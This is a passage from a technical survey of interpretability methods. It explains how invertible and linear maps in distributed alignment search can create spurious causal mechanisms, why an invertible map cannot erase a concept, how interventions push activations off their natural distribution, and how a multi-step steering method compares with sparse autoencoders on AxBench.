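Rotations are less prone to this, but they can still show it. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks. Accuracy stayed at chance in small networks and rose only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

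### Restricting the map

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the theorem to older philosophical arguments that threaten to make the claim that a system implements a computation trivial. They ask whether allowing only a narrower class of maps would solve the problem. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in exchange for accuracy. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) is stricter, using only linear maps that can't make any vector longer.

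Linearity alone is not enough, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed. Suppose an activation has two coordinates: g, which records whether the subject is a man (−1) or a woman (1), and n, which makes the next verb plural if it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so their activations are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Nothing in the network connects g to the verb. Now take the invertible linear map

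g′ = g, n′ = n − g

The man's code is (−1, 0) and the woman's is (1, −2). Copying the woman's first coordinate into the man's code gives (1, 0), which decodes to (1, 1), so the verb becomes plural. This connection between gender and number exists only in the map, although the result makes it look as though the network uses gender to choose the verb's number.

A rotation can't do this as easily, because it reads and writes along the same direction. If that direction has components r₁ and r₂, swapping along it changes n by r₁r₂ times the difference in g. Since r₁r₂ is at most ½, n can rise from −1 to at most 0, and the verb does not become plural. A rotation would have been enough if n had started closer to zero.

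The researchers produced this false link between gender and verb number in Pythia-1B with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. A more worrying case was two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where the model plausibly computes whether to carry a one. Rotations had not revealed such a variable, but the new map revealed coordinates that seemed to control it. A successful edit makes the model answer 81 instead of 91 when adding 27 and 64.

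Three tests suggest that these coordinates are not the model's carry variable. Deleting them reduced addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although later layers may have compensated. The inputs also differed along one direction while the answer changed along a perpendicular one, whereas for a genuine number-agreement feature, inputs lay in the region that produced their own output. Finally, the researchers could use the same difference between inputs to change the sum by amounts other than 10, but a carry should change it only by 10.

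Accuracy alone can't identify a mechanism, as both these maps and the transcoder that gave the right outputs while skipping a step show. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that, for invertible translations in general, exact agreement between a model and its translation under interventions doesn't show where each variable is represented.

### An exact inverse removes nothing

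An invertible map cannot erase a concept, because anyone can undo it. If a classifier can predict gender from h, we can decode the code back to h and apply the same classifier with equal accuracy. Nonlinear concept erasure therefore has to discard information. With an invertible map, only the edit between encoding and decoding can discard information, and it removes only what is in the edited coordinates and nowhere else in the code.

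In the gender example, setting the first coordinate of both codes to zero gives (0, 0) for the man and (0, −2) for the woman. The second coordinate still distinguishes them perfectly because it was defined as n − g. Decoding then puts the difference into the coordinate that controls the verb. The remaining information doesn't come from reconstruction error, since the map has an exact inverse.

### Exact decoding to unfamiliar activations

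An exact inverse maps every code back to an activation, but it may be one that no input would produce. Suppose a model's activations fill a circle of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the center. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that, among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes always avoid this problem.

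A perfect normalizing flow would have independent coordinates, so swapping coordinates between random inputs would give another typical code. But concepts are often correlated in real text, so a map that gives each concept its own coordinate usually can't also make the coordinates independent.

Grant and colleagues measured how far three methods move language models' activations from natural ones: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and swapping rotated coordinates. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far one set of points has to move to match another. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from natural ones than natural ones were from each other. This doesn't necessarily matter, since the difference may not affect what later layers compute.

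An edit can produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network that recognizes class A using two of its three hidden units. When they added the average difference between the classes to an example of class B, the network classified it as A, with a score of 0.5. The entire score came from the third unit, which is inactive on every natural example. In an extended version of the network, the edit also had a delayed side effect. A signal from elsewhere in the network could now change the answer to a third class, though it would have been too weak to do so without the edit.

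To keep swaps realistic, Grant and colleagues trained the rotation with a penalty that pulls each edited activation toward the average natural activation with the intended values. On artificial data, this reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while swap accuracy stayed above 99%. Rotations with smaller distances also tended to work better on classes they had not been trained on, and distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. In the Alpaca experiment, a light version of the penalty reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. But the method requires natural examples with the right combination of values, and Grant and colleagues caution that an unusual pathway may still be active even when the distance is small.

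### Exactness without a list of features

An invertible map doesn't provide the long list of sparse features that makes autoencoders useful for exploration. It has as many coordinates as the activation, so it can't give every concept its own coordinate if the model represents more concepts than the activation has dimensions. Individual coordinates also aren't necessarily interpretable. In BERT, the perfect alignment for word entailment used a large block of the 768 rotated coordinates. DAS leaves the remaining coordinates unexplained and requires researchers to propose an algorithm first, so it is better suited to testing a specific hypothesis than to discovering what a model represents.

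Steering alone may not require readable features. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network that moves activations toward a concept described in words. It makes three small moves, each depending on where the last one ended, and edits the activation directly, so it needs neither a decoder nor an inverse. On AxBench, which scores steering from 0 to 2, it scored 1.015 for new concepts in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.837 when limited to one move and 0.762 for prompting the model. In Gemma-2-9B, its lead over prompting was much smaller, with scores of 1.113 and 1.091. On concepts from its training data, it scored 1.025 in the 2B model and 1.185 in the 9B model, while sparse autoencoders scored 0.151 and 0.191. Part of that gap may reflect how the benchmark chose autoencoder features, a method that Assogba and colleagues had criticized.
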